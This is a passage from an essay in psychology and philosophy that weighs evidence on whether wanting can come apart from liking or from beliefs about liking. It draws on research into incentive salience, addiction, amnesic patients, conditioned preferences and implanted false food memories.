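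Some existing results favour the explanation based on nearness to the reward. Pushing the food flap in Balleine's experiment and the last step in the chains that Balleine and colleagues studied are both actions, yet both changed without any new tasting. Robinson and Berridge also cite an experiment in which a sodium shortage directly increased rats' pressing of a lever they associated with salt. A defender of the Pavlovian explanation can reply that a flap or lever so close to the reward is itself a cue for it. This is plausible, and Dayan and Berridge suggest that cues and actions further from a reward may be more resistant to changes in its value. But the reply makes the two explanations hard to distinguish, and the formula of Zhang and colleagues is compatible with both, because κ affects only what is immediately ahead.

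### Addiction and disappointment

Drug addiction is the main human example of wanting without expecting to enjoy. Berridge and Robinson propose that addiction is essentially an excessive growth of "wanting". Repeated use of drugs such as cocaine and heroin makes the dopamine system over-responsive for a long time, so κ stays high for the drug and its cues. According to Zhang and colleagues, a cue can then cause a relapse even in an addict who gets little pleasure from the drug and expects little, and long after withdrawal symptoms have ended. Relief from withdrawal cannot explain a relapse that late. They think that each kind of reward has its own κ, which is why drug addicts mostly crave drugs, though the effect sometimes extends to other rewards, as when cocaine addicts become unusually preoccupied with sex.

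Robinson and Berridge argue that if activity in the brain's reward circuits can turn disgust into attraction, it could make the cues for an already pleasant drug overwhelmingly attractive. The comparison is imperfect because the sodium shortage made salt more pleasant as well as more attractive, whereas on their theory addiction can increase the attraction alone. The salt experiment is good evidence that "wanting" can grow suddenly, but showing that it can grow without an increase in pleasure requires other evidence, such as the effects of amphetamine.

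Addicts' answers about what they expect may also depend on when a researcher asks them. Someone may say in a clinic that the drug no longer gives her any pleasure, but expect to enjoy it a great deal when she sees it an hour later. To establish that she wants it without expecting to enjoy it, the researcher would have to ask her while she is craving it.

Moors (2014) suggests another interpretation in *Dissociations registered in different behavioral channels may point at conflicting wantings*. When one measure indicates wanting and another indicates no liking, the two may reflect different wants, each with its own liking. An addict may want the drug and like it in some way, but also want to abstain and be pleased when she manages it. If a researcher measured her wanting for the drug and her liking for abstaining, the two would seem not to match. This could explain many addicts' conflicting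 reports, but not the behaviour of someone who kept taking a drug that gave her no pleasure or relief on any measure.

Disappointment can produce a milder conflict between wanting and liking. In *Lusting While Loathing* (2010), Litt, Khan and Shiv found that people who had failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than people who had won it, but were also more likely to trade it away once they got it. In the paper's second experiment, people who had failed to get a reward they expected became more likely to choose a similar item but evaluated it less favourably. The effect was strongest in people who do not feel emotions intensely.

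The losers came to want the prize more and like it less, but they may still have expected to enjoy it. A loser may have imagined that the prize was better than it was and traded it away when it disappointed her. Her desire would then have followed from an ordinary mistake about what she would like. Or she may have been paying to undo her defeat, without caring much about the prize. The second experiment is harder to explain by a false expectation, provided that people already thought less of the item when they chose it.

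### One value system or two

Rolls thinks that liking and wanting are normally two aspects of one system. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) defines a reward as anything an animal will work for, motivation as the state of working for a reward, and emotion as the state that follows when the animal gets or misses it. Rolls estimates that genes specify about a hundred basic rewards, including the taste of salt when the body lacks it. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* adds the evolutionary argument that an animal will not seek a reward unless it is motivated to, so it is efficient for the same genes to make the animal both work for the reward and enjoy it.

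The salt experiment fits this theory well, because the rats' liking for salt and their attraction to its cue changed together. Rolls also explains cases in which the two seem not to change together. He takes Berridge's "wanting" to be conditioned approach, which depends on the amygdala and the ventral striatum. Goal-directed actions depend on a different route, from the orbitofrontal cortex to the anterior cingulate cortex. Gnawing a lever does not get a rat salt, so it may be poor evidence of what the rat wants.

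The evolutionary argument gives a reason to expect that liking and wanting will usually agree, and Berridge accepts this. But the two could still separate when a drug or an injury affects one part of the system. The rats that lost their dopamine seemed to like sugar but did not eat, which suggests that this can happen. "Wanting" also affects more than how animals approach cues, because it can extend to the food itself. Dayan and Berridge point out that a cue for a food can make a rat work harder at an action that earns the same food, even if the cue and the action have never occurred together.

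Evidence from people supports Rolls's view of ordinary circumstances. *What a stimulus predicts, not what it depicts, determines striatal reward signals* reports that the nucleus accumbens responded much more strongly to food photographs that signalled an immediate delivery of food than to photographs from the same set that did not. Participants had been told what to expect, so this supposed signal of "wanting" followed a belief about what was coming, as one would expect if wanting and belief normally work together. But the comparison does not show whether the belief that mattered was that food was coming or that one would enjoy it.

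### Whether the pull is a desire

In his 2023 paper, Berridge treats incentive salience as a kind of desire, with brain mechanisms different from those of prediction. The salt experiment supports his claim that animals can want what they remember as bad. Whether they can also want what they predict will be bad depends on what counts as a prediction. If a prediction is just the value a cue has acquired through past experience, the rats predicted something bad. But on Dayan and Berridge's explanation, the rats' brains computed a positive value for saltiness in their new state. That looks like a prediction that the salt would be good, even though the rats had not learned this from experience.

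A stronger example would be an animal attracted to something that stays unpleasant. *Wanting what hurts* describes rats whose shocks from an electrified rod were paired with laser stimulation of neurons in the amygdala. The rats repeatedly climbed over a protective barrier to reach the rod, and sought out sounds and smells they had learned to associate with the shocks. The researchers think it may be more accurate to say that the rats "wanted" the rod than that they "wanted" the shocks, which may have remained as unpleasant as ever.

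If the rats were attracted to the rod but not to the shocks, they were responding to a cue and had no standing desire for what it brought. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* points out that incentive salience can also be unconscious and need not involve a goal. But it can still amount to a desire. When a cue makes a rat work harder for the food it signals, the rat is pursuing an outcome, though perhaps only until the cue disappears.

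Rats with a new salt appetite illustrate the difference. If they already had a standing desire for salt, they should have performed any action they had learned would bring it. In the studies that Robinson and Berridge cite, they did not do so until they had tasted the salt. Before then, a cue for salt could attract them strongly, but they seem to have desired the salt itself only once they tasted it.

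## Wants acquired from experiences that are forgotten or never noticed

Robinson and Berridge's rats had never enjoyed salt before they were drawn to its lever. A person might also want something she once enjoyed but cannot remember enjoying. Kahneman and colleagues assumed that their imaginary man with amnesia would have no preference between his two toasters once he had forgotten the shock. *Emotion-based learning* (Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues, 2014) describes a real patient who behaved differently. The Swiss doctor Édouard Claparède hid a pin in his palm and shook hands with a woman who had amnesia. The next day she refused to shake his hand, although she did not remember the pin.

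An experience may leave two traces. One is a memory of what happened, from which a person can form beliefs about what she enjoyed or disliked. The other is a change in how she responds to the thing when she meets it again. Remembering events depends heavily on the hippocampus and nearby structures in the medial temporal lobes. If the change in response depends on other parts of the brain, an injury could destroy the memory without affecting that change.

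However, a person can forget an experience and still believe that she enjoyed it. Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2012), in *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia*, distinguish episodic memory, in which a person relives an event, from semantic memory, which holds facts, including facts about herself. Most people have forgotten the first time they ate chocolate but still know that they like it. A person can also know that she likes something without knowing why.

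### Learning whom to like

Boswell, a patient at the University of Iowa, had lost the medial temporal lobe on both sides of his brain, including the hippocampus and amygdala, and had damage to connected areas of cortex. He had great difficulty learning new facts of any kind, including who people were. Tranel and Damasio (1993) report that he could still learn to associate new people with how pleasant or unpleasant they were.

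In an experiment that Turnbull and colleagues describe, researchers asked several people to play a "good", "neutral" or "bad" character when they met Boswell. A week later, the researchers showed him sets of photographs that included one of these people and a stranger, and asked him to pick the person he would like best. He chose the good character almost 80 per cent of the time and hardly ever chose the bad one, but he could not recall any of the people he had met, even with prompting.

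People tend to like things better simply because they have met them before, but this cannot explain Boswell's choices, since he had met the bad character too. He also could not have chosen by remembering how each person had treated him. Tranel and Damasio argue that only a patient like Boswell could show this kind of learning so clearly. A healthy person who picked the good character might just be remembering who had been kind to her.

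This is good evidence that a preference can form without a memory to support it, but Boswell may have believed that he would enjoy the good character's company. Turnbull and colleagues quote the question as whom he would like best, so his answer was at least a guess about what he would enjoy. He may have looked at the photograph, felt warmth towards the person, and concluded that he would like that person. A better measure of desire would be to seat the good and bad characters at opposite ends of a room and see which one Boswell joined. The researchers would also have to ask him what he thought of the two people.

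It is also doubtful whether his preference was a standing desire. Someone with a normal memory who likes a new acquaintance may think of him the next day and call him. Boswell could not, because he could not bring the acquaintance to mind. A standing desire can go unfelt until something brings it to mind, so his preference might still qualify. But he needed an outside reminder, such as a photograph, which makes his preference look more like a want triggered by a cue.

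### Choosing cards

Each person Boswell met was consistently pleasant or unpleasant. Many things people learn to want or avoid are more mixed, and psychologists often study this kind of learning with the Iowa Gambling Task, in which participants draw cards from several decks. Some decks seem rewarding at first but lose money in the long run, and others are better overall.

Turnbull and Evans gave this task to SL, a man with profound amnesia after a stroke, over three weeks. He did as well as healthy participants every week, and much better in one. He could not recall the previous sessions or recognise the examiner. But the researchers changed the pattern of rewards between sessions, so a preference left over from the week before might not have helped him. His scores are therefore better evidence that he could learn during a session than that he kept what he learned for a week. He might have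 formed a belief during a session about which decks he liked and forgotten it later.

Other patients with amnesia have done much worse. Turnbull and colleagues cite a study of 11 patients, six with damage to the medial temporal lobe and five with damage to the basal forebrain, in which nine performed at chance and two came to prefer some decks. In another study, none of five patients with damage to the hippocampus on both sides came to prefer the better decks. A man with Alzheimer's disease chose consistently better than chance over three weeks, but Turnbull and colleagues accept that SL may be a fairly rare case. The many failures suggest that learning to prefer a deck sometimes requires conscious memory.

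It is also unclear whether healthy people form their preferences without belief. The researchers who devised the task reported that some healthy participants chose better and better without being able to say which decks were good. But they had asked general questions, such as what participants knew and felt about the game. When Maia and McClelland asked more specific questions, participants could say after 20 cards how good or bad the decks seemed, and after 50 cards most could identify the good ones. Most of those who were choosing well also had conscious feelings about the decks, so belief and preference may have developed together.

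In the same task, some patients with damage to the lower middle part of the frontal lobes could say which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. This looks like belief without desire, but the patients believed that the decks lost money, not that they would dislike them, and they presumably still wanted to win. The damage may have prevented them from using what they knew, or made an immediate gain too tempting.

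### The response without the facts

Bechara, Tranel and colleagues (1995), in *Double dissociation of conditioning and declarative knowledge*, found a clearer separation, although they measured a bodily response and not a preference. They presented three patients with sights and sounds, some of which they paired with a stimulus to which the body reacts without any training. A healthy person in such an experiment learns to react to the signal itself, for instance by sweating slightly, and can also say which signals came with the stimulus. The patients differed in which of these they learned:

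| Damage on both sides of the brain | Learned the bodily response | Learned which signals came with the stimulus |
|---|---|---|
| Amygdala | No | Yes |
| Hippocampus | Yes | No |
| Both | No | No |

The patient with damage to the amygdala and the patient with damage to the hippocampus form a double dissociation, so the two kinds of learning probably depend on different processes. But there was only one patient with each kind of damage. *Impaired fear conditioning following unilateral temporal lobectomy in humans* (LaBar, LeDoux and colleagues, 1995) provides group evidence for the role of the amygdala. Patients who had had part of the temporal lobe surgically removed on one side were worse than healthy people at learning a fear response to a signal. LaBar and colleagues ruled out difficulty sensing the signals or producing the bodily response as the cause. However, the operation affects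 more than the amygdala, so the study cannot show that losing the amygdala alone would have the same effect.

These experiments separate knowing what a signal predicts from reacting to it, but they don't directly separate beliefs about liking from desires. The patient with amygdala damage knew which signals came with the stimulus, which is different from believing that she would enjoy something. The bodily response is also different from a desire, since somebody may sweat before giving a speech she badly wants to give. Even if fear always included a desire to avoid something, people might come to want things by a different process.

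Boswell's case suggests that they do. Like the patient who learned neither the response nor the facts, he had lost both the amygdala and the hippocampus, yet he learned to favour people who had been pleasant to him. Perhaps people form preferences for others by a process that does not need the amygdala. Or perhaps meeting someone is a more powerful lesson than a series of sights and sounds, and enough of Boswell's brain remained to learn from it.

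### Preferring sugar without recognising it

Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues (2005), in *Preferring one taste over another without recognizing either*, studied B, a 72-year-old man who could choose between tastes he could not identify. A herpes infection had damaged his brain in 1975. According to Caltech's *Preferring taste and recognizing it may involve separate brain areas, study shows*, the infection destroyed his amygdala, hippocampus and insula (which is involved in taste), and he could remember things for only about 40 seconds. B may well be Boswell, since the same laboratory studied both and their injuries were similar. If so, the two experiments provide evidence from only one person.

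*Choosing between the indistinguishable* (2005), a blog summary of the study, reports that B tasted 38 drinks one at a time, each a solution of either sugar or salt. He called them all delicious and said they tasted like pop. Healthy people, and patients whose brain damage had spared the insula, stopped drinking the salt solution after one sip. The researchers then ran 19 trials in which they asked B to sip one drink of each kind and finish the one he preferred. He chose the sugar in 18 of them. Someone choosing at random would do this well only about once in 26,000 attempts. B also refused to drink the salt solution when the researchers urged him to.

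B probably wasn't choosing by smell, because healthy people could not tell the drinks apart by smell and his own sense of smell was badly impaired. Adolphs and colleagues also think it unlikely that he was choosing by how the liquids felt in his mouth.

B's opinion of each drink by itself did not predict his choice. He called both delicious, and his reportedly pleased expression suggests that he enjoyed the salt solution when he had nothing to compare it with. But he may have formed a different opinion when he tasted the two together. Adolphs and colleagues suggest that the comparison gave him a conscious feeling that he would rather drink one than the other. If so, he had something close to a belief about which he liked better. He lacked a belief about what he was drinking, as Anna would if she preferred one of two unlabelled dips without knowing that it contained olives.

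B's preference may also have rested entirely on how the drinks tasted at the time. According to Caltech's account, he had no preference unless he could compare the drinks within the 40 seconds his memory lasted. If so, he had not acquired a want from an experience he later forgot. The researchers could have tested whether he was able to by always serving the sugar drink in a blue cup and the salt drink in a red one. After a few minutes' break, they could have offered him both cups and watched which he reached for before tasting anything. A preference for the blue cup would have shown that the earlier drinks had changed what he wanted.

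### Patterns that came with food

People with undamaged brains can also acquire a preference without knowing where it came from. In an experiment reported in *Conditioned Preference in Humans* (Johnsrude, Owen and colleagues, 1999), 20 people performed a counting task on a touch screen. Over 180 trials, they also saw three abstract patterns that seemed incidental to the task. One pattern came with food and encouraging sights and sounds on 90 per cent of the trials in which it appeared, and with no food and negative feedback on the other 10 per cent. The other two patterns had different reward schedules. The researchers assigned the patterns to the schedules at random, so that people would not prefer the most rewarded pattern just for its looks.

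Participants later preferred the pattern most often paired with rewards to the one least often paired with them, but they did not attribute their preference to the rewards. The demanding counting task presumably helped keep them from noticing the connection.

They were therefore unaware of what caused their preference, but they knew they had it, since they could say which pattern they preferred. They may have believed they liked the pattern as soon as they began to prefer it. They had presumably also noticed the food and whether they enjoyed it, but most likely not that it tended to arrive with a particular pattern. Because the pattern was only a signal for the food, preferring the pattern is not the same as coming to want the food.

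In what psychologists call evaluative conditioning, people come to like or dislike something because of what has accompanied it. An experiment in *Flavor evaluative conditioning and contingency awareness* casts some doubt on whether this happens without people noticing. Participants tasted one flavour with sugar and another with Tween, an additive with an unpleasant taste. When they later tasted the flavours again, they preferred the one that had come with sugar, but only if they knew what each flavour had been paired with. The paper contrasts this result with earlier studies, in which people had apparently learned to prefer a flavour without being aware of the pairing.

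This result does not prove that knowing about the pairing caused participants to prefer the flavour. Those who paid more attention may have been more likely both to learn the pairing and to acquire the preference. Some may have noticed that they liked one of the flavours and inferred that it had come with the sugar. Knowing about a pairing was also not enough to change what people liked. When the researchers used colours instead of flavours, participants knew which colour had come with which taste, but their liking for the colours did not change.

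### Tastes after the loss of one's past

Patients who forget their earlier lives raise the separate question of whether an old want can outlast the memories that went with it. People with dissociative amnesia cannot retrieve memories of their own lives, usually after psychological trauma, although ordinary brain scans show no damage. Many can still learn and remember new things. Staniloiu and Markowitsch collect reports of patients with this condition and related ones.

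A 58-year-old man whom his doctors called Andrea had lost the memory of his past and had difficulty recognising food by sight or taste, but he still disliked coffee and tomatoes. Another patient, a heavy smoker, stopped completely as soon as his amnesia began. Staniloiu and Markowitsch suggest that aversions may survive amnesia better than attractions.

Two patients are not enough to establish this, and Andrea may not have kept an aversion. If coffee still tasted bitter to him, he could have disliked each new cup for its taste, without retaining anything from the cups he had drunk years before. It would be stronger evidence of an aversion if he had refused coffee before tasting it and without knowing what it was.

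The smoker's case is more surprising because, on Berridge and Robinson's theory, years of heavy smoking should have made cigarettes and their cues attractive to him. If that attraction survived, he should have felt it even without remembering that he smoked. His smoking may have depended on habits and plans that the amnesia disrupted. He may also have kept craving cigarettes without smoking them, perhaps because he no longer thought of himself as a smoker.

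A third patient, N.N., was 37 when he went out on his bicycle to buy bread rolls, kept cycling for days, and ended up in a psychiatric hospital with no memory of his past. After he returned home, he stopped driving and changed his job. He also gained 15 kilograms, though he denied feeling hungry and said no food tasted particularly good to him. If he gained the weight by eating more, he may have been eating without much hunger or pleasure. But weight can change for many reasons, and it is not a good measure of what someone wants.

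Staniloiu and Markowitsch conjecture that patients' tastes change partly because some of the brain structures involved in remembering one's own life also help process rewards. If so, the condition may directly alter what patients want, rather than doing so by making them forget what they used to enjoy. Patients can also relearn facts about their past, as N.N. did, so a man may avoid tomatoes because his wife has told him that he hates them. Researchers also have to consider whether a patient is faking.

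### Finding out what one likes by watching oneself choose

N.N. did not recognise his wife but went home with her anyway. A woman of 25 who had lost her memory of the previous five years did much the same. Staniloiu and Markowitsch wonder whether such patients keep some familiarity with their families that they do not acknowledge, or are just unusually suggestible. The woman herself said that the man who came to collect her must be her husband because he had mentioned her brother's name.

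People can make the same kind of inference about their tastes. Suppose Anna eats olives at a party without noticing that she enjoys them. At the next party, she keeps reaching for the dish and concludes that she must like olives. Her desire came first, and she formed the belief by observing what the desire made her do. If a researcher then asked her, she would say that she liked olives, and the researcher might naturally but wrongly suppose that she had come to want them because she believed she liked them.

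This possibility makes the experiments on preference harder to interpret. Johnsrude and colleagues' participants may have discovered that they liked a pattern only when they had to choose one, or they may have already believed that they liked it. Researchers might be able to distinguish the two by asking some participants whether they had any opinion about the patterns before they chose, and asking others afterwards. If those asked first sincerely said they had no opinion but then chose the rewarded pattern, this would be fairly good evidence that the preference came before the belief.

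Asking someone whether she likes a pattern could change the result, because she may then look at it more closely and make up her mind. With most people, a researcher can ask for a first opinion only once. A patient with a memory as short as B's could answer the question, forget it, and then choose, and the researcher could repeat the experiment with the order reversed. But the patient would also have to learn from the rewards without remembering them, and most amnesic patients score poorly on the gambling task, so such a patient would probably be hard to find.

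## False beliefs about what one likes

Patients with amnesia can lose the belief that an experience gave them. Experimenters can also do the reverse and convince a person that she enjoyed something she never enjoyed. These false beliefs are useful to study because pleasure normally comes with both the belief and the want, and could cause each of them. When Anna enjoys an olive, concludes that she likes olives and then wants more, the conclusion may have caused the want, or the enjoyment may have caused both separately. But if Anna has never liked olives, and somebody convinces her that she loved them as a child, the pleasure of eating them cannot be the reason she starts to want them.

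Two rival explanations would remain. The suggestion might make olives more attractive to Anna whether or not she believes it, as pleasant music in an advertisement might do for a product. Or she may have liked olives a little all along, and accepted the suggestion because it matched that liking.

### Asparagus

In *Asparagus, a Love Story*, Laney, Morris and colleagues (2008) tried to convince students that they had loved asparagus as children. In the first of two experiments, 128 students in California filled in questionnaires, believing the study was about food and personality. One item asked how confident they were that they had loved asparagus the first time they tried it. A week later, each student received a profile of their childhood tastes, supposedly generated by a computer from their answers. For 63 students, the profile included a love of cooked asparagus, and they had to imagine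 where they had eaten it and with whom. The other 65 students' profiles did not mention asparagus.

Laney and colleagues excluded 31 students who were already fairly confident that they had loved asparagus. Among the 46 left in the group that received the suggestion, confidence rose by 2.6 points on an eight-point scale, compared with 0.2 points among the 51 remaining controls. The researchers classed 22 of the 46 (48 per cent) as believers, meaning students whose confidence had risen and who later reported either a memory of loving asparagus or a belief that they had. On average, believers rated their liking for asparagus at 6.1 out of 8, and controls at 3.8. Believers were also more eager to order it in an imaginary restaurant and willing to pay more for a pound of it. Fourteen controls, but no believers, said they would never buy asparagus.

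In the second experiment, with 103 students in Washington State, 53 per cent of those who received the suggestion and had not already been confident became believers. They again reported liking asparagus more than controls did, but they did not become more willing to order it. Perhaps they had changed their opinion of asparagus without coming to want it. But with only 21 believers, the experiment could easily have missed a small change in what they wanted.

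A more serious problem is that the students were not randomly assigned to believe or disbelieve that they had loved asparagus. Some controls also thought they had, and their comments suggest they reasoned that since they liked it now, it could have happened. A student in the other group who reasoned the same way would have counted as a believer, even though her liking had caused the belief rather than the reverse.

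The ratings of a photograph of asparagus in the second experiment illustrate the problem. Believers rated it 5.1 out of 8 for how appetising it looked, controls 4.0, and students who had rejected the suggestion 2.6. The average for everyone who had received the suggestion was about 3.9, almost the same as for the controls. The suggestion may have made asparagus look better to some students and worse to others. Or it may have had no effect on how asparagus looked, and students who already found it appetising may just have been more likely to believe the suggestion.

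Laney and colleagues found no significant difference either between everyone who received the suggestion and the controls in how much they liked asparagus, wanted to order it or would pay for it. They argue that this rules out a simple association between asparagus and a pleasant thought, since such an association should have affected everyone who received the suggestion. The same result would be expected if the suggestion had mostly separated people who already liked asparagus from those who didn't. Existing taste cannot explain everything, though, because believers in the first experiment started out no keener than controls to order asparagus, and became keener.

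### Comparing everyone who received the suggestion

A later experiment gives a clearer answer. In *False memories, but not false beliefs, affect implicit attitudes for food preferences*, Howe, Anderson and Dewhurst (2017) assigned each of 120 British students one of four vegetables, choosing one that the student did not remember loving the first time they tried it. To make the false profile more convincing, they filled the rest of it with events that the student had confirmed a week earlier. They also asked students who received the suggestion to imagine the scene and list at least three details. Of the 75 students analysed in this group, 52 (69 per cent) became believers. The table gives average liking for the vegetable, out of 8. The third row combines the first two.

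| Students | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the suggestion (52) | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| Rejected it (23) | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Everyone who received it (75) | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Controls (31) | 3.3 | 3.3 |

Some of the difference between the first two rows comes from sorting, since the students who rejected the suggestion had liked their vegetable less to begin with. But the whole group given the suggestion started level with the controls and finished 1.5 points higher, so here the suggestion did change what students said they liked. Believers' willingness to order a dish made from the vegetable also rose, from 3.4 to 5.1. The groups were not perfectly comparable, because the last 24 students all received the suggestion once there were enough controls.

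It is less certain that belief was responsible. Students who received the suggestion also imagined enjoying the vegetable, which might have made it more appealing even without any belief about the past. Those who rejected the suggestion did the same exercise and showed no effect, but they may have imagined the scene half-heartedly.

Bernstein, Scoboria and Arnold (2015), in *The consequences of suggesting false childhood food events*, addressed the role of belief by pooling data from eight experiments with 1,369 participants. (Both asparagus experiments are among the eight, so the analysis does not confirm them independently.) Some of the suggestions were that people had loved a food and others that it had made them ill, so the researchers reversed the scores for the second kind. They then estimated the strength of each link in standardised units, in which 0 means no relationship:

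1. The suggestion increased belief in the event by 0.24.
2. An increase in belief went with a change in liking of 0.26.
3. If the suggestion acts only through belief, its total effect on liking should be about 0.24 × 0.26 = 0.06.
4. The total effect was in fact 0.06. Once the researchers allowed for belief, the effect that remained was −0.01, or practically nothing.

The effect on people's intention to eat the food followed the same pattern but was weaker. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the suggestion works entirely through belief.

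That would mean the suggestion does not work like music in an advertisement. But the second link is only a correlation. The researchers left prior liking for the food out of the analysis because two of the experiments had not recorded it. People who had always liked asparagus might have accepted the suggestion more readily, which would produce the same correlation with cause and effect reversed. The total effect was also small.

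The analysis also leaves unclear how belief about liking is related to desire. When a student rates how much she likes to eat asparagus, she is reporting a belief about liking, whereas her willingness to order it is closer to a desire. Bernstein and colleagues wanted to test whether the suggestion changed the belief and thereby the desire, but they could not because answers to the two questions were too highly correlated (0.69). The belief and the desire may really go together, or students filling in a questionnaire may work out what they would order from what they think they like.

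### Giving the expected answer

A student who has just been told by a computer that she loved asparagus may guess that the researchers expect her to want some. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. Laney and colleagues tried to hide their study's purpose by including asparagus in long lists of foods. They also gave students a questionnaire that measures how favourably people present themselves. If students were just trying to please the researchers, high scorers should have been the most likely to accept the suggestion. But those who accepted it scored no higher than the others, and in the first experiment high scorers' confidence rose less.

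This is evidence against deliberate pretence, but a student might still give asparagus a high rating because she sincerely thinks that someone who loved it as a child ought to. The same worry applies to *False Memories About Food Can Lead to Food Avoidance* (2005), in which Bernstein, Laney and colleagues told students that dill pickles or hard-boiled eggs had once made them ill. They acknowledge that some participants might have connected the suggestion with the later questions about what they would eat.

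The effects were modest. In an experiment with 237 students, the suggestion did not significantly reduce the intention to eat pickles or eggs. In a second experiment, with 180 students, 25 per cent of those who received the pickle suggestion came to believe it, as did 31 per cent of those who received the egg suggestion. Those who believed the pickle suggestion rated their likelihood of eating pickles at an imaginary barbecue as 2.4 out of 8, compared with 3.5 among students who had received the egg suggestion. The difference for eggs was smaller and not quite significant.

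### Eating less egg salad

Observing what people eat is a better test than asking what they would eat at an imagined barbecue. In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, Geraerts, Bernstein and colleagues (2008) told 120 Dutch university students that egg salad had made them ill as children, and told 60 others nothing about egg salad. Later in the same session, the students listened to a fake explanation of the study while caterers served sandwiches with five different fillings. An experimenter who did not know which students had been told about the illness recorded what each student took.

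Four months later, 153 of the students came to what they thought was an unrelated taste test in another laboratory. They rated several sandwiches and could then eat as much as they liked. None guessed that the research was about false memories, so they were probably not trying to give the expected result.

At the first meal, students who had received the suggestion ate fewer egg-salad sandwiches than controls did, even if they had not believed it. Geraerts and colleagues suggest that the thought of being ill was enough to put them off. So a false suggestion can change what people want without changing what they believe, which is evidence against the claim that the effect depends entirely on belief. Four months later, only the 35 believers who returned still ate less egg salad than controls, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. They ate as much of the other sandwiches as everyone else.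 Belief may make the effect last, although people who accept such a suggestion may also differ from those who don't in how long they think about it.

Someone may avoid egg salad because she fears it will make her ill, while still believing that it tastes delicious, so an aversion to egg salad is not quite the opposite of a desire for asparagus. The asparagus suggestion is closer to a belief about liking, but neither Laney and colleagues nor Howe and colleagues gave their participants anything to eat.

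The evidence also conflicts on whether a false belief is enough without an apparent memory. In the pooled analysis, people who only believed the suggestion changed their ratings about as much as those who claimed to remember the event. But in a 2012 experiment, Scoboria, Mazzoni and colleagues suggested to people that peach yogurt had made them ill, and only those with a false memory ate less of it. Howe and colleagues found something similar when they timed students sorting pictures of the vegetable together with pleasant or unpleasant words. Students with a false memory responded more favourably to the vegetable, while those with only a belief did not, though they said they liked it more. If a false memory includes an imagined taste, it may affect people in a way that a belief about their childhood does not. The yogurt experiment is the stronger evidence, however, because reaction-time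 tests of this kind predict behaviour poorly.

### Defending a face one rejected

A person can also form a false belief about her tastes from what she seems to have chosen. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces. In some trials, the researchers secretly swapped the photographs and presented the rejected face as the chosen one. People often failed to notice the swap, a failure psychologists call choice blindness, and might then explain what they liked about the face they had rejected.

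The researchers later asked participants to choose again from the same pairs of faces. After an undetected swap, they were more likely to choose the face they had originally rejected, and their ratings of the faces moved in the same direction. Falsely believing that they had preferred a face therefore seems to have made them prefer it.

This resembles the way Anna learns that she likes olives by noticing that she keeps reaching for the dish, except that the participants never made the choice attributed to them. The experiment also avoids a weakness of the food studies, because the researchers decided which choices to swap. People are probably less likely to notice a swap when they have no strong preference, but that would not explain why they later favoured the face they had rejected.

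The second choice is still poor evidence of a desire. Participants received nothing by choosing a face, and in choosing the more attractive one they were making a judgment. They may have kept a false belief about which face they found attractive and reported it again. Thinking of reasons may also have drawn their attention to good features they had overlooked. A stronger test would use posters that people could take home, and would record which poster they later put on the wall.

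### Miswanting

Outside the laboratory, people often form false beliefs about what they will enjoy without anyone deceiving them. Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2000) call it "miswanting" when people want things they will not like when they get them. Someone may imagine the wrong event, such as a holiday with the sunshine but without the airport. She may also mistake a present feeling for a reaction to the future, as when a hungry shopper buys more food than she will enjoy eating. People also underestimate how well they will adapt. In a study by Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues (1998), young academics expected to be much happier in the years after getting a permanent post than in the years after being refused one. But academics who had been refused in the past were about as happy as those who had succeeded.

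Berridge and Aldridge would call such choices mistaken but rational. Whether these choices can show that a false belief produced a mistaken want depends on how wanting is defined. Gilbert and Wilson treat wanting as, in effect, a prediction of liking. If that is a definition, a mistaken prediction is automatically a mistaken want, and no example could show that the belief produced the desire. On the action-based definition, a researcher would have to measure the belief and the desire separately. The study of academics measured what people predicted and how happy they were, but not how hard they worked for the post.

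It is unclear why the hungry shopper buys a third pizza. Her hunger may lead her to buy it by making her expect to enjoy it. Or hunger may directly make her want the pizza more, as a sodium shortage made the salt lever more attractive in Robinson and Berridge's experiment, while also raising her expectations. This second explanation doesn't apply to the students who were told that they had loved asparagus, because the profile did not make them hungrier.

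### Tasting the food afterwards

Suppose Anna is convinced that she loved olives as a child, but finally eats one and finds it horrible. She will probably stop believing that she likes olives, though she may still believe that she used to. On the instrumental account, her desire for olives should disappear as soon as she stops expecting pleasure from them. On Railton's theory, the disappointment should weaken the desire directly, perhaps gradually as she eats several olives.

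However, the false belief might change how the olive tastes. In Geraerts and colleagues' taste test, four months after the suggestion, believers rated the appearance and flavour of the egg-salad sandwiches lower than the other students did. If they really enjoyed the sandwiches less, a false belief about their childhood had changed what they liked in the present. Someone who falsely believed that she had loved asparagus might likewise enjoy it more, and would then have an ordinary reason to want it again. But the flavour ratings are self-reports, and the believers may have reported what they expected to taste. Filming their faces as they took the first bite, as Berridge and his colleagues do with rats, could help to show whether they enjoyed the sandwiches less or only expected to.

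Researchers can also test whether the new want depends on the belief by correcting the belief and seeing whether the want survives. Wang, Otgaar and colleagues (2019) came close to this in *The Consequences of Implicit and Explicit Beliefs on Food Preferences*. They told 161 people that egg salad had made them ill in childhood and guided them through imagining it, after which 66 reported a memory of the event. The researchers then told half of these 66 that the event had never happened. Seventeen of the 33 gave up the belief, and four others doubted their memories without any correction, so 21 people had a vivid memory that they no longer believed.

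People who believed the event had happened liked egg salad less, even after adjusting for how much they had liked it two weeks before. Having a memory of the event made no detectable difference. This suggests that the dislike depended on the belief and went away when people stopped believing, as one would expect if it came only from the belief. But the correction came within minutes, before a lasting aversion had much time to develop, and the people who accepted it may already have been the least affected by the suggestion. Belief also had no detectable effect on how willing people were to order egg salad in a restaurant, so the experiment is better evidence about what they thought they liked than about what they wanted.

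The students in Geraerts and colleagues' study kept avoiding egg salad for four months, but they also kept the false belief, so the study does not show that their aversion had become independent of it. To test this, the researchers could have told half of the believers the truth at that point and invited everyone to another meal a month later. If some believers had accepted the correction and no longer expected egg salad to taste bad or make them ill, but still avoided it, their aversion would no longer have depended on the belief.

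Researchers could test whether believers' new want for asparagus is intrinsic, or whether they want it only as a means to pleasure, by offering them another vegetable that they expect to enjoy just as much, as in the test suggested for Michelle's trees. None of these experiments did so.

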